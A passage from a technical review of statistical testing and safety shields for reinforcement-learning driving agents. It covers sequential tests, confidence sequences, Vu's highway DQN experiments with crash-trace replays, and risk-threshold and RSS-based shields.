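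The user chooses the tolerance freely and, unlike a statistical margin of error, it does not depend on the number of runs. Vu also simulated a duel among 100 cowboys, which ended within 125 shots in 56 per cent of 100 runs of a detailed model and in 63.13 per cent of 10,000 runs of a simplified one. The two results do not contradict each other, because the exact confidence interval for 56 out of 100 is 46 to 66 per cent. A check with a tolerance of 1 percentage point around 63 per cent would nevertheless have failed on the small sample.

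The minimum and maximum need even more care because they do not limit the results of later runs. If runs are independent and no two have the same top speed, the chance that a second set of 1,000 runs will contain a higher speed than the first 1,000 is exactly one half.

For a hypothesis test, the user enters a probability, a significance level and the direction of the test. For example, a left-tailed test can check the hypothesis that at least 98 per cent of runs are crash-free, at a significance level of 5 per cent. It rejects the hypothesis if the number of crash-free runs is implausibly low. Suppose 974 of 1,000 sampled runs are crash-free. If the true rate were exactly 98 per cent, the probability of 974 or fewer crash-free runs would be about 11 per cent. Because this probability is above 5 per cent, the test does not reject the hypothesis.

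Failing to reject the hypothesis that 98 per cent of runs are crash-free does not show that the agent is that safe, because a small sample rarely leads to rejection. If the true rate were 98 per cent, 4 or more crashes in 100 runs would occur 14 per cent of the time, so the test does not reject the hypothesis even though only 96 per cent of the runs were clean. A developer who wants evidence of safety should try to reject the opposite claim, that at most 96 per cent of runs are crash-free, using a right-tailed test. If the true rate were 96 per cent, 974 or more clean runs out of 1,000 would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. A result of 974 clean runs therefore leads to rejection and is good evidence that the rate is above 96 per cent.

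### Wald's sequential test

The number of runs does not have to be fixed in advance. In Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the standard method for deciding after each run whether to continue, the tester compares two specific rates. Suppose these are 98 and 96 per cent crash-free runs, and the developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction. The test keeps a score, which starts at 0 and changes after every run by the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 98 per cent than at 96:

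- A clean run adds ln(0.98/0.96) = 0.0206.
- A crash adds ln(0.02/0.04) = −0.693.

*Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) gives the stopping limits as log(β/(1 − α)) and log((1 − β)/α), where α and β are the two permitted error rates. With both at 0.05, the limits are −2.944 and +2.944. The developer accepts 98 per cent when the score reaches the upper limit and 96 per cent when it reaches the lower one.

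If no run crashes, the score reaches the upper limit after 143 runs, because 2.944/0.0206 is just under 143. Each crash lowers the score by as much as 33.6 clean runs raise it, so about 34 more clean runs are needed to reach the limit. If the first five runs all crash, the test ends in favour of 96 per cent.

The 974 clean runs and 26 crashes in Vu's study give a score of 20.08 − 18.02 = 2.06. If the score had not crossed a limit earlier, the test would still be undecided after these 1,000 runs, and 43 more clean runs would settle it in favour of 98 per cent. The observed rate of 97.4 per cent lies between the two hypotheses, in what *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) calls the indifference region. The developer has declared in advance that either answer is acceptable there. Distinguishing 97.4 from 98 per cent requires a narrower region and therefore a longer test.

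At a true rate of 98 per cent, the test needs roughly 420 runs on average, compared with about 770 for a fixed-sample test with the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer runs on average when one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. The test takes longest at a true rate near 97.1 per cent, where the expected change in the score per run is zero. It then needs about 600 runs on average, and a single test can take much longer. The developer learns only which of the two rates fits better and would still need an interval to know how safe the agent is.

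### Looking at the results early

Wald's test allows a decision after every run because its limits take the repeated checks into account, which ordinary confidence intervals do not. Suppose a developer calculates a 95 per cent interval after 100 runs and, if it is too wide, another after 200. Each interval misses the true rate 5 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of them misses is about 8 per cent. With ten equally spaced checks, it is about 19 per cent. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for some true rates and error levels, a developer who calculates a Hoeffding or exact binomial interval after every run and never stops is certain to see one that excludes the true rate.

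A developer who adds runs until the lower limit passes 96 per cent, and then reports the interval, has selected a lucky stretch of results. Muškardin's comparison of two agents carries the same risk because it repeats Fisher tests. Kueffner and colleagues found that most published methods for statistical model checking of MDPs with unknown probabilities apply the full allowed error probability each time they check the results, which invalidates the methods' proofs.

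One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent error allowance among the looks, for example 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, but the intervals are wider than necessary because the method treats each look as a new experiment. A confidence sequence takes into account that later looks include the earlier runs. It gives an interval after each run, and with 95 per cent probability all the intervals contain the true rate. The developer can therefore look at any time and stop for any reason.

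One way to construct such a sequence is to predict, before each run, the probability that it will be clean. The prediction is (clean runs + 1)/(runs + 2), counting the runs so far, so it starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one clean run and 3/4 after two. For any candidate rate q, we multiply the probabilities that these predictions gave to the actual results, and divide by the probability of the same results under q. If q is the true rate, the expected value of this ratio is always 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. We therefore discard every q for which the ratio reaches 20.

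After n clean runs in a row, the forecaster's product is 1/(n + 1). If the true rate of clean runs is q = 0.9, the probability of that result is 0.9ⁿ. The ratio of the two, 1/((n + 1) · 0.9ⁿ), first exceeds 20 at n = 69, so 69 clean runs rule out a rate of 90 per cent, however often the developer has checked the results along the way. With a two-sided exact interval and a sample size fixed in advance, 36 clean runs would have been enough.

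For 974 clean runs out of 1,000, the interval that allows testing to stop at any time is about 95.0 to 98.9 per cent, compared with 96.2 to 98.3 for the exact interval. The extra width is often worth accepting, since an agent that is clearly good or clearly bad needs far fewer than 1,000 runs. On a set of MDPs with unknown probabilities, Kueffner and colleagues needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the earlier sound method, though part of the gain came from a better choice of which actions to sample.

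Robotics researchers have the same problem with physical trials, where each run takes a person's time. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares robot policies sequentially, using measures more informative than success or failure, and finds that both techniques reduce the number of trials. *AnyRank* (2026) extends this approach to ranking several policies, which requires controlling the errors of many comparisons at once.

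### Conditions on the sample

All these calculations assume independent runs. If a program resets the random number generator to the same seed before each run, a thousand runs of a deterministic agent are one run repeated a thousand times. Using 100 traffic scenes ten times each is a less obvious mistake. If nothing else varies, 970 clean runs out of 1,000 amount to 97 out of 100, and the exact interval is 91.5 to 99.4 per cent instead of 95.7 to 98.0. The seconds within a run are not independent either, since a car that is too close now will probably still be too close in the next second. The 60,000 seconds in 1,000 one-minute runs therefore provide only 1,000 independent results.

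The policy must also stay fixed. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that simulating an MDP requires specifying a strategy first, and the resulting estimate applies only to that strategy. An agent that keeps learning during the test has a different policy by the end, and one that still takes 5 per cent of its actions at random has a different crash rate from the same agent without random actions.

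Choosing the agent with the best test result tends to overstate its success rate. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of an agent during training, all with a true success rate of 97 per cent, and tests each on 1,000 runs. The best result will be about 98 per cent on average, by luck alone. Testing the chosen version again on fresh runs removes this bias. Adjusting a safety rule until the recorded runs look good creates the same bias, and fresh runs remove it there too.

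An agent's overall success rate depends on how often each starting situation occurs. For example, an agent might finish 99 per cent of its runs safely in light traffic and 83 per cent in dense traffic. If one run in ten starts in dense traffic, the overall rate is 97.4 per cent. If half of them do, it is 91 per cent, although the agent has not changed. More runs do not correct a wrong mixture, and the interval around 97.4 per cent does not include uncertainty about the mixture or any difference between the simulator and a real road. It is therefore better to state the mixture with the result and to report dense traffic separately.

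Finally, developers usually check several properties on the same runs. With six properties and a 95 per cent interval for each, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be as high as 30 per cent. If the properties were independent, it would be about 26 per cent, and the developer could use the Šidák correction. But they are not independent, because a run with a crash will usually violate the distance rule as well. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction for results from the same runs, which divides the permitted error by the number of properties and does not require independence.

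Dividing the 5 per cent error among six properties leaves 0.83 per cent for each interval. The interval for 974 clean runs then widens from 96.2–98.3 to about 95.8–98.5 per cent, and Hoeffding's bound requires 27,404 runs instead of 18,445. This increase is modest for six answers, but the developer has to list the properties before seeing the runs. Someone who searches the traces for an interesting pattern and then tests it on the same traces has in effect tested many properties, and no longer knows how much to correct for them.

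## How failing runs expose weaknesses in the agent

A crash rate alone does not show a developer what to repair, so in his first highway study Vu searched the recorded runs for the decisions that preceded the crashes. He found faults in the reward, the speeds available to the car and the safety rules.

### Two agents and 4,000 runs

Vu trained two DQN agents on a three-lane road. The first, Base, used the simulator's default rewards. Because Base drove dangerously, he trained a second agent, Higher Penalty, changing the collision reward from −1 to −2 and the reward for driving in the right-most lane from 0.1 to 0.2. Both agents had the same network design and trained for 20,000 steps without a shield.

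He then ran each agent 1,000 times without the guards of the B model and 1,000 times with them. A run lasted 60 seconds unless the ego vehicle crashed first. These are the shares of runs that satisfied each of six safety properties:

| Property | Base | Higher Penalty | Base with guards | Higher Penalty with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 45.4% | 78.5% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Speed above 20 m/s | 93.4% | 76.9% | 91.4% | 83.0% |
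| Speed below 30 m/s | 95.2% | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Braking at no more than 5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accelerating at no more than 5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safe distance from other cars (2 m sideways, 10 m lengthways) | 6.4% | 41.6% | 49.2% | 70.5% |

SimB also estimated averages over the same runs. The last row below follows from the distances and the crash rates:

| Average per run | Base | Higher Penalty | Base with guards | Higher Penalty with guards |
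|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (s) | 38.85 | 53.02 | 56.71 | 59.16 |
| Speed (m/s) | 23.37 | 21.14 | 21.49 | 20.95 |
| Distance (m) | 876 | 1,117 | 1,213 | 1,238 |
| Time in the right lane (s) | 31.69 | 47.07 | 42.26 | 48.73 |
| Total reward | 30.41 | 39.90 | 42.88 | 44.20 |
| Kilometres driven per crash | 1.6 | 5.2 | 14.8 | 47.6 |

Without guards, Base crashed in 54.6 per cent of its runs, on average about 21 seconds after the start. It drove fastest and covered the least distance. With guards, Base crashed less often than Higher Penalty did without them, even though Base drove slightly faster.

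Random variation in traffic cannot explain differences this large over 1,000 runs. Random variation in training is harder to rule out, because Vu compared only one trained network for each reward. He also changed the collision penalty and the right-lane reward together, and an agent that changes lanes less often has fewer chances to hit another vehicle while doing so. To find out how much the penalty contributed, a developer would have to train several agents with each combination of penalty and reward.

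### How much risk the reward allows

Vu concluded that Base sometimes preferred speed to avoiding a collision. The reward function shows how it could come to do so. His text gives 0.5 as the reward for top speed, but the default in the code published by the Farama Foundation is 0.4, the value he also names in a later chapter. The code rescales the sum of all rewards so that each second earns between 0 and 1. For Base it adds 1 and divides by 1.5, and for Higher Penalty it adds 2 and divides by 2.6:

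| One second in the right lane | Base | Higher Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| at 20 m/s | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| at 30 m/s | 1 | 1 |
| with a crash at 30 m/s | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of r in every second is worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r, in total. For Base, driving at 20 metres per second forever is therefore worth 7.3, and driving at 30 without ever crashing is worth 10. Now suppose that driving at 30 carries a crash probability of c in each second. Its value V then satisfies

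V = (1 − c)(1 + 0.9V) + 0.33c

and V falls to 7.3 when c is about 0.037. A driver with this risk would crash in 89 per cent of one-minute runs, yet would earn as much discounted reward as a slow driver who never crashes. With the rewards of Higher Penalty, the two drivers are equal at a risk of 1.8 per cent per second. Vu's change halved the risk that was worth taking, but a driver at this new limit would still crash in two thirds of one-minute runs.

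The rescaling itself makes a large difference. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, states that shifting all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is true only if the agent cannot end the episode early. Here a crash ends it, and with Base's original rewards the two drivers would be equal at a risk of 21 per cent per second. The same page advises against negative rewards because an agent might crash on purpose to escape them.

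The reward does not fully explain Base's driving, however. Vu appears to have scored both agents with the default reward, because his table gives Higher Penalty a total of 39.9, and its average speed and time in the right lane would give about 40 under the default reward and about 45 under its own. If so, Higher Penalty earned more of the default reward than Base, which was trained on it. A rough calculation with discounting also puts Higher Penalty ahead, but only slightly (about 7.3 against 7.0). Base had therefore also learned its own task badly, and longer training might have helped even without a new penalty.

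Total reward is also a poor measure of how well an agent drives from one second to the next. The guards raised Base's total by 41 per cent only because it survived 46 per cent longer. Its reward per second fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

### A requirement that the agent never learned

Vu deliberately tested some properties that the reward did not contain. The clearest example is the safe distance, which Base kept from start to finish in only 6.4 per cent of its runs. The simulator's developers had left distance out of the reward on purpose. The Farama Foundation explains that they wanted sensible behaviour to emerge from a simple reward, since a driver who leaves room is better prepared if the car in front brakes.

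In Base, the agent did not learn to keep a safe distance. Perhaps the cars in front braked hard too rarely for the agent to learn from it, or perhaps the speed was worth the risk. The low figure is not enough to tell which, but it does show that a developer who requires a safe distance has to enforce or encourage it, for example with a term in the reward, a guard, or training traffic that brakes more often.

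Base kept a safe distance throughout 6.4 per cent of runs. A single second too close to another car was enough to fail a run, so this figure doesn't measure how long Base drove too close. A collision always violates the distance rule, so these runs all belong to the 45.4 per cent without a crash. That leaves 39 per cent of all runs in which Base came too close to another car and avoided hitting it only by luck.

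| | Base | Higher Penalty | Base with guards | Higher Penalty with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-free runs that broke the distance rule | 86% | 47% | 46% | 28% |

Even the best combination came too close to another car in more than a quarter of its crash-free runs, which a developer who counted only crashes would miss.

Vu suggests that keeping a safe distance matters much more for avoiding accidents than obeying the speed limit. This is plausible, and the guards improved distances and crash rates together. But part of the association is true by definition, because every crash breaks the distance rule. Testing the claim would require checking whether runs with an early near miss are more likely to crash later.

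### Speeds and accelerations

Higher Penalty fell to 20 metres per second or below in 23.1 per cent of its unguarded runs. Vu notes that the shortfalls were slight and that driving too slowly did not seem to cause crashes. He left the rules unchanged because braking below the minimum can be sensible.

The simulator's design suggests a harmless explanation for some of these violations. In the formula on the Farama Foundation's *Control* page, the car's acceleration is proportional to the difference between its target speed and its current speed. A car that slows from 25 metres per second to its lowest target of 20 should therefore approach 20 from above. But the model records speed along the road, and a car that changes lanes points slightly sideways. At an angle of 5 degrees, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves along the road at about 19.9. Higher Penalty drove close to 20 most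 of the time, so almost any lane change could bring its recorded speed below 20 and break the rule. If the traces confirm this, the developer should correct the property rather than the agent.

No run broke the acceleration limits. Vu expected this because the simulator limits acceleration to 5 metres per second squared by default, and he took the result as a check on the implementation. However, in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action*, this limit applies to a different set of actions, in which the agent controls the throttle directly. Vu's agents have five actions, of which only FASTER and SLOWER change the target speed, in steps of 5 metres per second.

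These steps explain the result just as well. Vu calculated acceleration from observations one second apart, and in that second the car can normally gain or lose no more than about 5 metres per second. Its acceleration at a particular moment could be higher. Right after FASTER raises the target by 5, the controller sets an acceleration of 5K, where K is its gain, and this exceeds the limit whenever K is greater than 1. The 100 per cent result therefore shows that average acceleration over each second stayed within the limit. It is not evidence of careful driving, because the agent could hardly have exceeded the limit on that measure.

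### Braking at the minimum speed

With guards, Higher Penalty still crashed in 26 of its 1,000 runs. Vu went through the traces and found that in almost all of them, the ego vehicle was approaching a slower car at 20 metres per second and the agent kept choosing SLOWER, which has no effect at that speed.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 17. The gap shrinks by 3 metres every second, so the cars collide after ten seconds. In the trace, the operation SLOWER appears repeatedly while the ego vehicle's speed stays at 20. A person who steps through one such trace can see this within a minute, but could not detect it from the crash rate or the average speed.

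In the last seconds before such a crash, the network is not at fault, because braking is a sensible choice that the simulated car cannot carry out. The guards cannot prevent the crash either, since they only remove actions from a list that contains no effective brake. An earlier lane change might have avoided some of these crashes, so the agent is partly at fault, but the obvious repair is to let the car drive more slowly.

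One of the 26 crashes had a different cause. The ego vehicle and another car were in opposite outer lanes, and both moved into the centre lane at once. The guards check where the other cars are when the agent decides, and the other car had not yet entered the centre lane, so they allowed the move. To prevent this crash, a rule would have to treat the centre lane as occupied whenever a car in the far lane could move into it. This would also forbid many harmless lane changes, and one crash in 1,000 runs is little evidence for deciding whether the rule is worthwhile.

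### Why a slower minimum looked safe

Vu found that lowering the minimum speed slightly, for example to 19 metres per second, was not a good solution. The ego vehicle then sometimes drove more slowly than every other car, and the traffic disappeared ahead of it. It had no collisions because no other cars were left nearby.

The simulator's traffic setup makes this likely. With a speed limit of 30, the other cars start at 21 to 24 metres per second, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*. The program places the ego vehicle first and adds each other car ahead of those already on the road, so the ego vehicle starts at the back. At 19 metres per second, it falls behind any car that keeps its starting speed by at least 120 metres a minute. It can still run into a car when driving at 20 metres per second, because other cars may slow down later.

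Most of Vu's measures would favour such an agent. If it drove alone in the right lane at 19 metres per second for a full minute, it would not crash and would keep a safe distance from other vehicles. It would cover 1,140 metres, more than either agent averaged without guards. Under the default reward it would earn 44.0 points, almost as many as Higher Penalty's 44.2 with guards. It would violate only one of the six properties, the minimum speed, and Vu had good reason to treat small violations of it as minor.

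A developer can detect the problem by measuring how much traffic the agent meets, for example by counting the seconds with another car less than 50 metres ahead. Dividing the number of crashes by those seconds would then give a fairer comparison between agents. Higher Penalty started each run at 25 metres per second and averaged about 21, so it must have driven near its minimum speed most of the time. Some of its clean runs may also have ended on an empty road, but Vu does not give the figures needed to check.

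### Replaying two recorded runs

To connect a crash with the safety rules, Vu records a run without guards and replays it with the guards on. ProB starts in the first recorded state and goes through the recorded actions in order. If an action's guard holds, ProB carries out the action and moves to the next recorded state. Otherwise, the replay stops. The neural network does not run during the replay.

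Vu describes two such traces, both among the scenarios published by the HHU STUPS Group. In one, the ego vehicle approaches another car and slows down in time. With a third car in the centre lane, the agent stays behind the car in front instead of changing lanes. The whole trace is still possible with the guards on, so the agent behaved correctly without help in this run.

In the other trace, the agent moves from the right lane to the centre lane at high speed. It then approaches a car in front, brakes too late and hits it. With the guards on, the replay stops at LANE_LEFT, because the rules forbid that lane change. Vu concludes that the shield could have avoided the collision, although a replay cannot show whether the agent's next choice would have been safer.

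The blocked step is also not necessarily the mistake that matters most. Suppose the ego vehicle has just entered the centre lane at 30 metres per second, with a gap of 19 metres to a car travelling at 21. Each SLOWER reduces its speed by 5 metres per second, evenly over one second. The result then depends on when the agent starts to brake:

| Braking begins | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| at once | 11 m |
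| after 1 second | 2 m |
| after 2 seconds | crash |

The rules would block the lane change in all three cases, although the lane change leads to a crash only if the agent also brakes late. A developer who looks only at the blocked step would blame the lane change. Blocking it would prevent this crash, but an agent that brakes late may crash in many situations that do not begin with a lane change.

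### The repair loop

Vu and Leuschel later turned this procedure into a loop, which they used to improve a set of rules with distances that depend on speed:

1. They run the agent many times with the current rules.
2. They estimate the crash rate and other measures from these runs.
3. They replay the crashes and look for the decisions that led to them.
4. They change the rules to forbid those decisions.
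5. They replay the same crashes with the new rules, and then return to step 1.

Vu did the simulation and the replays, and Leuschel changed the B model. If a crash can still be replayed in step 5, the new rule has failed to block it, and they don't need a new simulation to know this. If the replay stops, they have to run the agent again, since the change may have moved the crash elsewhere. Vu expects the crash rate to fall in the new simulation but warns that a change can also make the agent less safe.

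Replaying only the crashes favours rules that are too strict. A rule that permitted only SLOWER would block nearly all of them, but also nearly every useful run. The developer should therefore also replay crash-free runs and count how many the new rule blocks. If it blocks most of them, the fact that it also blocks a particular crash is weak evidence for the rule. This check matters a great deal for Base, because 86 per cent of its crash-free runs broke the distance rule, and the guards would probably stop many of them too.

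The loop also needs a sensible stopping criterion. Vu considers the rules sufficient when a simulation produces no more crashes, but adds that testing critical situations is also crucial. These tests are necessary because 1,000 runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of 0.3 per cent, and because dangerous situations may hardly ever occur in ordinary traffic.

Some weaknesses may not show up in any run. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) analysed two networks trained in the same highway simulator, for a case study partly inspired by Vu's results. They first proved which actions are safe for a car in a single lane with another car ahead or behind, then searched mathematically for every situation in which a network would choose any other action. They note that such a search can find unsafe behaviour that never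 appears in tests, for instance because of limitations in the simulator.

Their method does not need to start from a crash, and it covers all situations in the model at once. But it requires access to the network's weights and a proof for the traffic model. Their proof does not cover lane changes, so the method would not apply to the crash Vu recorded after a move to the centre lane.

### Trying the other decision

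A developer can test whether blocking an action would have prevented the failure by returning to the moment before it and letting the agent continue with the guards on. The simulator must be able to restore that earlier state and repeat the other drivers' random choices. If those choices differ, a better result may come from easier traffic.

*CounterPlay* (2026) applies this idea to the training of driving policies. The method goes back to a state before a failure, tries different driving, and checks that the car recovers before using the recovery for training. The other cars receive the same random draws in both attempts. Going back a fixed 10, 30 or 50 decisions worked less well than choosing the starting point with a network that estimates the value of each state. Going back ten decisions may not be far enough to avoid the crash, whereas fifty may include a lot of driving that had nothing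 to do with it.

A developer can also change the situation and keep the agent as it is. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for the smallest set of elements in a failing run that has to change for the failure to disappear. For a highway crash, this might be the speed of one particular car. The method then searches for the closest version of the run that does not fail and uses simulation to confirm that this version avoids the original failure. In almost every setting, it found closer versions than the two methods it was compared with. The smallest change shows which parts of the scene the crash depended on, but a developer may not be able to make that change, since they do not control the speed of other cars on a real road.

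For Vu's crash, the most useful test would be to repeat the run up to the lane change, then continue it perhaps 100 times both with and without the guard, varying how the other cars behave. If 80 continuations crashed without the guard and only 5 with it, the case for the guard would be strong. If 30 crashed in both groups, the guard would have replaced some crashes with others without reducing the total.

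### Why the network chose the lane change

Even a successful repair does not explain why the network moved left, and Vu acknowledges that he cannot fully answer this. In the run where the agent braked in time, he writes that it seems to be aware of the car in the centre lane. A person might have stayed behind for that reason, but the network would produce the same trace if it chose SLOWER at short distances whatever the neighbouring lane contained. Removing the centre-lane car from the observation and running the network again can help distinguish the two explanations. If the network still chooses SLOWER, that car did not determine the choice.

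*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes its search for actions that would have led to a better outcome from earlier research, which explained decisions by asking how the state or the agent's goal would have to differ for the agent to choose another action. A better action may be all a developer needs to prevent a crash, but finding out where else the agent will make the same mistake requires knowing the reason for its decision.

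The network's Q values can help narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose Base gave LANE_LEFT a Q value of 6.2 and the car crashed in the fourth second after the decision. At high speed in the centre lane, the discounted reward up to and including the crash is about 2.8. If repeated runs from the same state usually crashed as well, the network clearly overestimated the lane change, and more training on such situations might correct it. If most runs ended well and the average return was close to 6.2, the network's estimate was accurate and the reward made the risk worth taking, a fault that more training would not remove.

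Neither result explains where an overestimate came from. *D'BEAST* (2026) traces an agent's preference for one action over another back to specific training experiences. For an agent in the driving simulator CARLA, it repeats the recorded training exactly, except that it leaves out a chosen bad experience, such as a safety violation. It then measures how much this changes the difference between the Q values of two actions. If the agent's preference for braking over accelerating shrinks, the omitted experience contributed to that preference.

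Retraining the agent with one event left out shows how that event affected what it learned, which no trace of the finished agent can show. This would be practical for Vu's small networks, which each took about 15 minutes to train, though leaving out 500 crashes one at a time would still take 125 hours. The method also requires a complete log of the training, and an event can appear unimportant because many similar ones remain in the data.

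Vu considers other explanation methods for neural networks but does not rely on them, because they may describe the network inaccurately and can contradict each other about the same decision. Using the B model avoids this problem because it does not require explaining the network's reasons. When a replay stops at LANE_LEFT, anyone can confirm that the lane change broke the rule by checking the positions and speeds.

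## Blocking unsafe actions, and testing whether the block works

Developers can use replays to improve a set of safety rules one crash at a time, but they also need a sound basis for choosing the rules and a test hard enough to distinguish a good shield from a mediocre one.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Vu's shield acts before the agent chooses, by limiting its choice to the enabled operations. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this pre-shielding. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely, checks the chosen action, and replaces it if it is unsafe.

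The difference matters when several safe actions remain. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle was 25 metres behind another car with the right lane empty, and the agent rated accelerating highest. With the pre-shield, it moved right, which it rated higher than the other permitted action. A post-shield that always brakes in such cases would have chosen SLOWER, which the agent rated lowest. However, a post-shield works with any agent, whereas a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Some versions of deep Q-learning and Proximal Policy Optimization accept such a list.

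A post-shield can also distort what an agent learns during training. Suppose the agent chooses FASTER, the shield brakes instead, and the run continues safely. If the training program credits the reward to FASTER, the agent learns that accelerating towards a car earns reward. The review recommends crediting the action that the shield carried out.

Engineers used a similar arrangement long before shields were developed for learning agents. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs a machine until the machine nears the limit of what a simple, well-understood controller can handle, and then the simple controller takes over. For a car, the simple controller might only brake. The switch must happen while braking can still prevent a crash, so the difficult part is calculating that limit.

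### Risk thresholds

Vu chose his fixed distances by hand. A developer who has an MDP of the environment can have a model checker calculate which actions to block. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)

Here h is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability that any policy can achieve of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining steps. The risk is therefore the probability of a violation if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits a if

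risk(s, a) ≤ δ

where δ is a threshold chosen by the developer. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only those with the lowest risk.

The car heading for a wall makes a small example. It is four cells from the wall at speed 2, and each action fails with probability 0.2:

| Action at (4, 2) | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 0.8 × 0.008 + 0.2 × 0.36 | 0.0784 |
| keep speed | 1 × 0.36 | 0.36 |
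| accelerate | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.36 | 0.872 |

If the acceleration succeeds, the car is one cell from the wall at speed 3 and will certainly crash. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield allows only braking. With a threshold of 0.4, it also allows keeping the same speed, which leads to (2, 2). There, braking has a risk of 0.36 and the other two actions always end in a crash. No action at (2, 2) meets the 0.1 threshold, so a shield with that threshold would fall back on braking.

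The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) compares each action with the safest one available. It blocks an action if δ times its risk exceeds the lowest risk in that state, so with δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. This rule always leaves at least one action available, but it gives odd results at the extremes. With δ = 0.5, if the safest action has a risk of 40 per cent, the shield permits one with a risk of 80 per cent. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks even an action with a risk of one in a billion.

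Both rules limit the risk of each decision, but these risks add up over a run. The review illustrates this with a limit of 10 per cent over four steps. Suppose action A is harmless and action B causes a violation 8 per cent of the time. At every step, taking B once and then only A stays within the limit, so the shield permits B. But an agent that takes B at all four steps has a 28 per cent risk of a violation. A shield could track the risk already taken and forbid B after its first use, but according to the review, such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

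To rule out violations completely, the developer can replace the probabilities with an opponent who chooses the worst possible result of every action. An algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the opponent can force the agent into that set. When there are no more states to add, the agent can stay safe forever by moving only among the remaining ones. This works if the agent can evade its opponent. In one of the review's demonstrations, a delivery drone with such a shield never hit a second drone that was trying to collide with it, even during training. On the slippery road, however, the opponent could make every attempt to brake fail, so the car would be safe only if it stayed parked.

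### What a computed shield costs

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in Pac-Man. A full model of the game on the classic map has about 10⁵⁰ states, because it records which dots Pac-Man has eaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches him, and leaving them out reduces the model to about 10¹² states. They reduced the work further by looking only ten steps ahead, treating each ghost separately, and building a small model around each decision. The largest maze still required 269,426 calls to the model checker and about five and a half hours of computing.

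In the smallest maze, which had one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent. With four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score improved. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to prevent several ghosts from encircling Pac-Man, because every route was already bad by the time the shield could detect the danger.

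Pranger and Könighofer have since made computed shields easier to use with a Python library, TempestPy, which calculates all the risks once before training and then wraps the training environment. The user supplies an MDP in the PRISM language, a safety property, a threshold, and a function that translates observations into states of the MDP. The shield itself takes only a few lines of code, but Pranger and Könighofer describe building the model as a formidable challenge. Their software generates the model automatically only for a set of grid worlds they designed. TempestPy also has to list the states one by one, which restricts it to small models.

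In one of these grid worlds, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. With thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, it earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until the end of training.

A shield that permits a small risk can work better than one that permits none. The review describes a drone that delivers packages in gusty wind, with a shield that looks 20 steps ahead. When the shield permitted no risk, the drone had to take a long detour around the buildings and earned less reward. With risk thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than it did with the zero-risk shield or with no shield.

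### A safe distance that depends on speed

Nobody can list the states of Vu's highway, so this method is not available there. Leuschel based his improved shield on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the company Mobileye. They wanted to give an exact meaning to the legal duty to drive with reasonable care. RSS has five rules:

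1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Leuschel's model implements the first rule. It rests on a formula for the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

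If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The formula covers the worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car keeps accelerating until its driver reacts. Here is the calculation for a rear car at v_r = 25 metres per second and a front car at v_f = 20, with a reaction time ρ of one second and all accelerations at 5 metres per second squared:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
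|---|---|---|
| v_r · ρ | distance the rear car covers during the reaction time at its current speed | 25 m |
| ½ · a · ρ² | extra distance because it is still accelerating at rate a | 2.5 m |
| (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_min) | distance it needs to stop from its new speed of 30, braking at b_min or harder | 90 m |
| v_f² / (2 · b_max) | distance the front car covers before it stops, braking at no more than b_max (subtracted) | 40 m |

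The safe gap is 25 + 2.5 + 90 − 40 = 77.5 metres, but Vu's fixed rule permits FASTER at a gap of 40 metres. If the front car brakes fully at that moment and the rear car accelerates for one second before braking, they collide after three seconds, with the rear car still moving 15 metres per second faster.

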